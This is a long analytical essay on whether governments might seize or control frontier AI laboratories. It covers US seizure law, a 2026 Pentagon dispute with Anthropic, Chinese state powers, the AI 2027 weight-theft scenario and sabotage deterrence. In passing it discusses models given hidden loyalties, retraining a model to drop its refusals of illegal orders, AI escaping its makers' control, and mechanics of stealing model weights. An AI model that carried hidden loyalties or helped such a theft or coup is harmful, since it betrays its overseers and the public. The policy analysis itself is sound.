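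Under the act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Most closed developers sell answers from their models and never the weights, so they could argue that these rules let them reject an order for the weights. The government would have a better case if it demanded the service the company already sells, on different contract terms, but a weaker one if it demanded a retrained model, because that is a new product.

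The act originally also let the president requisition property for national defence, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The closest surviving power is section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which lets the president take possession of, and run, "any plant, mine, or other facility" whose owner refuses a qualifying order. The order must be for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A general-purpose chatbot hardly fits that description, though a model built for the military might.

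Section 706 of the Communications Act is broader but concerns communications. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president can close facilities for "wire communication" or put a government department in control of them, with compensation for the owners. The Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to sending messages. A government lawyer might argue that this covers a data centre that serves millions of customers over the internet. But such a data centre is mainly used for computing, and no court has tested the argument.

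If the government took the weights, it would probably have to pay for them. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. Nobody knows the fair price of a frontier model, but even tens of billions of dollars would not deter a government that believed its security depended on having the model.

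### Seized factories and the steel ruling

Between 1941 and 1945 the US Army took over more than two dozen private businesses, mostly to end labour disputes that threatened war production. In June 1941, six months before the country entered the war, about 2,500 soldiers occupied a North American Aviation plant in California where a strike had stopped work on military aircraft. Production resumed, and the Army handed the plant back in less than a month. The existing managers usually kept running a seized plant under an officer's supervision. When the managers of S. A. Woods, a Boston machine maker, refused to cooperate in 1942, the Army brought in another company to run the plant.

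A government that seized a laboratory would find it much harder to run with outsiders than with the existing staff. It could still use the weights, but few people outside the company could train the next model, and soldiers can't force researchers to do the thinking that requires. Seizure therefore works best if the staff are willing to stay.

The best-known seizure also led to a court case over what counts as a plant. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied a government order in a labour dispute. The Army took over more of the company's properties that December. A judge ruled that the wartime seizure law covered producers but not retailers. An appeals court disagreed, and the government returned the properties before the Supreme Court could rule. A laboratory's lawyers would probably make a similar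 argument, that a law written for factories and mines does not cover laboratories.

The main limit on presidential seizure is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman relied on his general powers as president, and the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either statute that allowed seizure. The Court ruled against him six to three.

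Judges now mostly use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. Where Congress has done neither, the outcome depends on the circumstances. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the president seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, which put Truman's order in the weakest category. An order to seize a laboratory without a statute authorising it would probably fail too. Its opponents could point out that Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, while the government would reply that nobody was thinking about AI then. An order under section 18 or a new law would be much stronger.

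The steel companies got their mills back after the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure, but a similar ruling would not reliably undo a seizure of model weights. The Court ruled within 55 days, which was exceptionally fast for a case of that importance, while soldiers or officials inside a data centre could copy a 2-terabyte model in about half an hour. A court could order the government to return the building and delete its copies, but the company could not check that every copy was gone. Judges can therefore protect weights reliably only if they act before the copying starts.

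### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI developer, then used procurement law instead. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the undisputed facts up to that summer.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Its terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

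That autumn, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

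Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

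Hegseth's addition may have been the most dangerous part for the company. Amazon and Google work for the American military and also supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic could have lost much of the hardware it runs on, without anyone entering its offices. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

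The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here", but the two sides did not reach a deal.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first law. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. Its judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against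 courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during an active war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The first law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. The company had presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. By then the government had stopped arguing that it could, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish the company for criticising the administration, in violation of the First Amendment.

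Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected one of Anthropic's claims, holding that the company had not shown that Trump lacked authority to order all agencies to stop using its products. Of Anthropic's claims, this was the closest to the steel case, *Youngstown*. The outcome fits that decision, since a president has far more freedom to choose which products the government uses than to seize a company's property.

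The appeals court judges in Washington took a different view of the second law, a 2018 statute covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. At a hearing in May, two of the three suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on old models that remain "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes these passages of the opinion.

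Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The two courts could reach different results on the designations because the statutes differ, but their findings on the Pentagon's motive contradict each other.

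| Government action | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the older procurement law | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law | In force; Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |
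| Defense Production Act order | Threatened but never issued |

Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It warned that other American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. Neither court has required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. By June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other systems, according to MeriTalk.

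The government never demanded the weights, and in a sense it didn't need them, because the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the ban technically, so officials willing to break the contract could have tried those uses anyway. The Pentagon wanted the legal right to those uses and a reliable supply of future models, and a copy of the weights would have provided neither. The dispute is good evidence that a government will put heavy pressure on a laboratory to control how it uses a model, but much weaker evidence that a government would seize the laboratory, particularly since other companies were willing to sell to the Pentagon.

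### Inspectors, vetoes and ownership

Several proposals in Washington would give the government a permanent role in AI development. They differ in who would decide what a model does.

| Kind of power | What the government can do | Example | Who runs the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Watch the work and test models | Government evaluators inside companies | The company |
| Veto | Stop a model's release or slow its development | Approval before release | The company, within limits |
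| Direction | Order particular work or set its terms | A Defense Production Act order | The company, under orders |
| Ownership | Choose the managers and hold the weights | A state-run AI project | The government |

Inspection and veto powers give a government oversight of a laboratory, but control requires direction or ownership. A regulator that can block a dangerous model can't use that model or make the company build a different one.

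The three main bills in Congress would have the government oversee AI laboratories rather than take control of them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The bills are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would also require approval before an advanced model is released. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

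The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would involve the government most deeply in the laboratories. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Setting those limits would come close to controlling the companies, because whoever sets them also influences which company leads. Placing evaluators on site would also give foreign spies more insiders to try to recruit. The evaluators could do most of their work by querying the models, so a careful law would give them no way to copy the weights.

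Trump's plans are harder to classify. In mid-September 2026 he announced a new agency called AI Force. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes it as his response to industry leaders who had spoken of a need to slow AI development. Announcing an agency does not give it new legal powers. A president can set up an office and give it work under existing law, but after *Youngstown* the office would need a basis in statute to enter laboratories or take their models. AI Force would be a form of oversight if it only coordinated tests and advice, but a form of control if it got authority to command laboratories or allocate their chips.

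Some people expect full government control. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would be leading a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for human-level AI, but proposed using contracts and funding for private companies. That approach would probably be easier than nationalisation, because researchers would stay with their employers and courts would have no seizure to review.

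Governments can also take a stake in a company. In 2025 the American government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. Earlier that year, in June, it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which has little financial value but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in a laboratory could let officials stop a sale to foreigners or block safety restrictions they disliked. A government's control depends on the terms of its shares, so a small stake can give it more control than a large one.

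### China's powers over its own developers

Chinese law gives the state much broader claims on companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and lets intelligence officers requisition buildings and communications equipment. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when security agencies ask for data. Public chatbots that could influence opinion need a security assessment before release. A Chinese developer could hardly win a ruling like the one Anthropic won in California, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

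The Chinese state also influences companies without formally taking them over. Many companies have Party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of a key ByteDance subsidiary and got a seat on its board. In 2025 news organisations reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, which would help keep valuable knowledge in the country.

No public case shows Beijing using these powers to order a developer to hand over a model. For many leading Chinese models it would have no need to, since anyone can download them. Lee cites a Taiwanese security firm, TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated hackers more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. The state can also buy much of what it wants from private hackers. Lee describes some at a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's intelligence ministry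 and army.

Beijing's power to compel companies would matter more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. It could then require early access, forbid publication or put the strongest laboratories under one state project. These broad powers also make it hard for a Chinese company to promise foreign customers that the state will never see their data or models.

### Data centres in a host country

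If a laboratory rents a data centre abroad, the host government can send police with a warrant, order local staff to cooperate, or cut off the electricity. The host has less to gain than the home government, because the company's researchers and management are usually elsewhere. But it can hold the machines indefinitely, so the chips' physical protections are weaker against it than against raiders who have to leave quickly.

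A host government can take power over decisions at a foreign-owned technology company. The Dutch government did so in September 2025, when it used a 1952 law to intervene at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared the loss of technology and production. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and the factory's managers rejected instructions from Nijmegen. Carmakers ran short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

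Each government controlled what was on its own territory, but neither controlled the whole company. A host that seized a foreign data centre would likewise get the local machines but not the company's training methods or next model. The Dutch retreat also shows how quickly retaliation can hurt a government that seizes a company. A Gulf state that took American machines would risk its future supply of American chips, and perhaps American military protection. This is a strong deterrent as long as the host expects to need both for years. It would weaken if the host valued the model in the data centre more than all future chip shipments, or was about to break with the United States anyway.

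Treaties can make it legally harder for a host government to seize a laboratory's machines. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which local officials may not enter without permission. An AI company could ask for similar immunity for its machines. Many investment treaties also require a host to compensate foreign owners for seized property, but payment years later would still leave the host with its stolen copy of the model weights.

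A laboratory is safer if it limits what the host government could take. It can keep its most capable unreleased models at home and send abroad only models that it already sells. It can also hold the decryption keys outside the host country, but a host government that acts without warning might still copy the decrypted weights from a running server. The home government may add conditions to its export licences for chips, although this gives it more influence over the laboratory.

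### Security, accountability and the risk of a coup

The best argument for state control starts with the threat of theft. Governments have counterintelligence services, classified warnings and armed guards, and no company can match an OC5 attacker in all of these. A single national project would also end the competition between American laboratories that makes strict security a disadvantage for each of them. If models become as powerful as their developers expect, it also seems odd to leave them under the control of a few unelected executives.

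Hegseth made a version of the accountability argument when he accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes it more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a fair point about weapons, since no army wants to need a contractor's permission during a battle, but it supports choosing another supplier more clearly than punishing the first one.

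History only partly supports the security argument for state control. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project with guards, censorship and isolated sites, but Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. State control can improve security, but it also puts the most valuable secrets in one place and makes it easier for foreign intelligence services to know where to look.

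The main argument against state control is that the government might use the model to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove an old obstacle to doing so, the need for many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to administer them and technicians have to keep systems running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Even the soldiers who took over Myanmar in 2021 needed technicians to shut down the internet.

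Suppose a plot needs n people, and each has an independent chance r of refusing in a way that stops it. The plot gets past all of them with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 3 percent chance of refusing, the probability that nobody refuses is about 5 percent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, that probability rises to 74 percent. These numbers are invented, and real refusals are not independent, since people watch what others do. But the calculation shows why replacing officials with obedient software could matter even if the remaining conspirators were no more loyal than before.

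Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into a model that others trust, or a small group could keep the strongest AI abilities for itself. State control of a laboratory could make the first and third easier, because the leaders who command the army would also control the model. A government that held the weights could retrain the model so that it no longer refused to help with illegal orders. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic refused, are among the things a coup would need most.

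An "all lawful uses" clause works well for ordinary disputes but gives limited protection against officials who use a model to carry out a coup. The clause formally forbids this, but those same officials decide first what is lawful, and courts may not hear about it until much later.

One good objection to the argument is that a coup still needs physical force, and AI can replace analysts and administrators sooner than it can replace an army. Another is that opponents may have capable models too, particularly while open models remain close to the frontier. Private control also would not fully remove the risk, since a laboratory's executives could build hidden loyalties into its models or sell their help to a general, and fewer people would be able to notice if the government were kept out.

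Government help with security is easier to justify than government command of a laboratory. Intelligence services can vet staff and warn of attacks without holding the weights, and inspectors can look for hidden loyalties in a model without being able to retrain it. Davidson and colleagues favour such divisions of power, along with rules that stop AI systems from assisting coups, whoever gives the order. These safeguards depend on officials obeying the law when it constrains them. Officials in the Anthropic case complied with Lin's injunction for more than five months while they fought it in court. But they had other suppliers and could wait, which might not be true of a government that believed a single laboratory held a decisive lead.

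## Scenarios and theories of conflict over AI models

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival close to a decisive lead in AI, so past cases are a limited guide. Researchers have tried to think through the decision by writing detailed scenarios, running exercises in which people play governments and companies, and applying deterrence theory.

Writing a scenario forces its author to fill in steps that a general warning can skip. To describe China stealing a model as a dated sequence of events, the author has to decide which model the spies take, how they get it out, whether anyone notices and what China does next. Readers can then dispute each decision. But a scenario can't provide a probability. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true as written, even if it also makes the story more convincing.

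The best-known scenario of conflict over AI models is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author once worked at OpenAI. *AI 2027* calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. It makes concrete predictions anyway, partly so that others can check years later who was right.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which they say made them more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject. In such an exercise, players take roles such as a president or the head of a laboratory and announce what they would do, and the organisers decide what happens. If a theft succeeds in most games, that may only mean the organisers made it easy. The players' choices, such as whether the "president" retaliates, are more informative, but players risk nothing and few have held such a post. In Intelligence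 Rising, a similar game, teams play governments and AI companies. Its facilitators reported in 2024, after 43 games, that the importance of cybersecurity was a recurring theme. Neither set of games was designed to measure how often a theft or an armed seizure would succeed.

### A theft in February 2027

The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In early 2026 OpenBrain meets RAND's security level 2 (SL2) and is working towards SL3. That summer the Chinese leadership begins merging the country's AI research around DeepCent and builds a huge, closely guarded data centre at a nuclear power station. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and is about six months behind.

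In the scenario AI 2027, China's intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They must choose between taking the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one while the defences improve. They wait until February 2027 and take Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

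The thieves get administrator access through an employee, who may be helping willingly, under pressure or without knowing it. They defeat the confidential computing that protects the weights and copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers. The operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started infiltrating the company too late.

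*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sets out its assumptions about security. In the forecast, a company reaches a security level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. This definition is more precise than RAND's, so the two scales differ slightly.

| Date | OpenBrain's level | DeepCent's level | Size of the best model | OpenBrain staff with access to key research secrets | Of these, leaking to China |
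|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1–2 TB | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 4 TB | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 8 TB | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 10 TB | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 8 TB | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 TB | 100 | 0 |

Dean extrapolates the number of spies from history, starting with a rate of 0.5 percent and letting it rise to 1 percent. The starting rate is roughly that among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project.

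The theft depends at least as much on the data centre's internet connection as on the spy. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the site can send out about 100 gigabytes per second, so the 3-terabyte file can leave within minutes. If a cap limited the thief to 20 gigabytes a day, the same file would take 150 days. The assumed speed also fits poorly with the scenario's own supplement, in which Dean describes restricting such fast connections as the main challenge in reaching level 3. OpenBrain has supposedly reached that level by the time of the theft. Dean also puts the best model at 8 to 10 terabytes around then, although at the assumed speed the larger file would take only minutes longer.

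Most of what follows in the scenario depends on OpenBrain noticing the theft. Once it does, military and intelligence personnel join its security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. If nobody had noticed the theft, there would have been no retaliation and no rush to improve security, and the thieves could have come back for the next model. About ten participants in a January 2025 forecasting session gave the US government, on average, a 47 percent chance of learning of such a theft within a month. Dean raised this estimate for the scenario.

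By August, China's DeepCent has improved its copy of the stolen model but is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and it is still two months behind. The American and Chinese governments then begin to discuss force. American officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, if necessary, to take data centres from OpenBrain's domestic competitors and give them to OpenBrain, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. In Beijing, the more cautious officials suggest another theft, perhaps by physically entering a data centre. The hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

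China steals weights only once in the story. That may overestimate the defenders, since the 2026 experiments showed that a thief can compress some models much further than a company would for its own use. The first theft could also fail.

Dean also reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Twenty-one agreed that a state "will most likely steal" frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Participants were agreeing with a statement, not giving odds, so the result does not mean that theft is 78 percent likely. Attendees are also probably more worried than most people. Still, many of them work on defences against such theft, and hardly any expected those defences to hold. Seventeen of the 27 thought that no company would reach SL5 without both legal pressure and government help.

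### How the scenario has held up

The scenario places the theft after December 2026, so the lack of a confirmed theft by then doesn't count against it. Its other assumptions are easier to check.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. It also found the race closer than predicted, with the top American companies at most two months apart. By August, the pace was 70 to 90 percent of that predicted, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

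| Assumption in the scenario | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain reaches SL3 during 2026 | The Financial Times rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | The authors estimated a lead of 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI research into one state-led effort from mid-2026 | Chinese companies still competed, and Moonshot gave away the weights of Kimi K3 |
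| China's main route to the frontier is stealing weights | Six Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale |
| In August 2027 the US considers using the Defense Production Act against AI companies | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 |

The scenario's forecast for American security has been close to accurate. It did worse on China, which has so far relied more on open competition and distillation than on secrecy and a single national project. A company that publishes its best weights has little reason to harden its data centres against thieves, so the scenario's air-gapped Chinese site also looks premature. Because the leading American companies' models are close in quality, a spy service that can't get into the best-defended laboratory could steal almost as good a model from the easiest of the others to rob.

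In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thought Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

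Lifland and colleagues are more cautious in predicting theft than they were in the story. If a company trains such a system soon, they think it likely that China could steal the training method, but only possible that it could steal the weights. The difference makes sense, because an employee can memorize a method and take it elsewhere. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes a more testable forecast. Its nine predictions for the coming year include the theft of a closed model's complete weights in an AI-led cyberattack.

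### Deterrence by sabotage

In the scenario each government reacts to the other's last move. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) asks whether the two sides could foresee those reactions and hold back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. With the clarifications that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, added six months later, the argument runs as follows:

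1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals could not trust a promise that it would hold back. The system might also escape its makers' control, which would endanger other countries too.
3. They would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival and try to stop it before it succeeded.
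4. They would be able to, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and the companies' security is lax.
5. If every leading state expects this, a bid for sole control looks likely to fail, and states have less reason to attempt one.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of "mutual assured destruction". A worried state would start by spying on the rival project. It could then covertly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting a training run so that the model turns out badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by discussing where the limits lie.

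Theft and takeover are meant to acquire a model, while sabotage is meant to stop it and succeeds if nobody ends up with it. Stealing a copy doesn't slow the rival's project, but it does end the rival's monopoly, which other states fear most. A state that could count on stealing each new model would have less reason to bomb the lab that makes them.

The two dangers also call for different security policies. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and mutual deterrence works only if each side can observe and sabotage the other's projects. Protection against theft requires the opposite in many respects. Some measures avoid this conflict, such as a cap on outgoing data, which slows copying without protecting the cooling system from a missile. The complete isolation required at SL5 would be harder to reconcile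 with MAIM because it shuts out saboteurs and foreign observers as well as thieves.

### Objections to the theory

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls an earlier proposal to limit AI by force. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That proposal depended on outsiders being able to recognise a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time. MAIM depends on much the same assumption, which several of its critics doubt.

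Part of the doubt concerns red lines, because AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a single event. A state could creep towards superintelligence without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors with no people involved. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet nobody has brought down the US power grid.

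The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while outsiders would find it much harder to tell when a laboratory had handed the last tenth of its research to AI. METR's estimate suggests that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably in 2026, and there is no public sign that any state tried to stop it. David Abecassis, another critic, adds that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier lines.

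Hidden progress is a related problem. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that a state might miss the signs of a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack needlessly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but say it would exist in any race to superintelligence. They suggest verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because a government that has already adopted a policy of sabotage and prepared the means is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that hasn't.

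States could also make their projects harder to hit by spreading the computing over many places or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is impractical for now, since the largest sites are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and hardening them would slow a state down in the race. The Emirati officials considering data centres inside mountains evidently think it is possible, at least for their most sensitive data. Bombing works better against a model in training than against a finished one, which survives if a copy exists elsewhere.

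Another weakness is that the state that most needs to sabotage its rival is the one behind in AI, so its AI-assisted hackers are probably weaker too. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 American sabotage slows the Chinese project by 40 percent, while Chinese sabotage slows the American one by 5 percent. These are guesses within a scenario, but if they are even roughly right, the weaker state would soon find that cyberattacks were not enough and would have to accept defeat or escalate to missile strikes.

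RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) stresses the danger of escalation. It calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warns of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. It also questions whether the threat would deter anyone, since a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. A government that expects a 70 percent chance of sabotage still has a 30 percent chance of success if it carries on, but none if it stops.

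Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the threat of sabotage makes that state spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is a more modest claim than the original one. The incentive problem remains unless an attack would do the racing state much more harm than the loss of its project, or unless the state gets something in return for stopping, such as a matching halt by its rival. The best case for MAIM may therefore be as a way to enforce an agreement that both sides already want.

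*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence. A state can be fairly sure that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation and that the attacker would be known, but neither is certain with sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a lead of a few months, about the gap between the United States and China, would be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by preventing a project from succeeding, not by punishing anyone, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit. They also expect that a recursion could turn a few months' lead into an insurmountable advantage. Most of the theory depends on whether such a lead would be decisive, which present evidence cannot settle.

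Other RAND work proposes making AI projects harder to disable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) suggests mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines. An enemy who could not destroy the submarines gained little by striking first. Similarly, a country whose AI industry could survive an attack would be a less tempting target and would have less reason to panic. The argument seems sound for sabotage and bombing, but resilience doesn't help against theft.

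### When a state would choose force over stealth

A government that wants to hold a rival's model, and not just stop it, has to compare two ways of getting it. Let V be the value of having a usable copy in time, p the chance of getting one and C the expected cost of the attempt, including retaliation. Force is the better choice if

(p for force − p for stealth) × V > C of force − C of stealth

If stealth has a 10 percent chance of success and force has a 60 percent chance, force is the better choice only when the model is worth more than twice the extra harm from retaliation. These numbers are invented, and no government could calculate the real ones accurately, but force would become more attractive if the model became more valuable, the expected retaliation became less harmful, or force gained a larger advantage over stealth in its chance of success.

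A state might turn to force when covert access fails. Covert theft is normally cheap, deniable and repeatable, so a state that can still steal has little reason to invade. In *AI 2027*, Chinese officials do not discuss entering a data centre until the Americans have tightened security. Hendrycks and Khoja argue similarly that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

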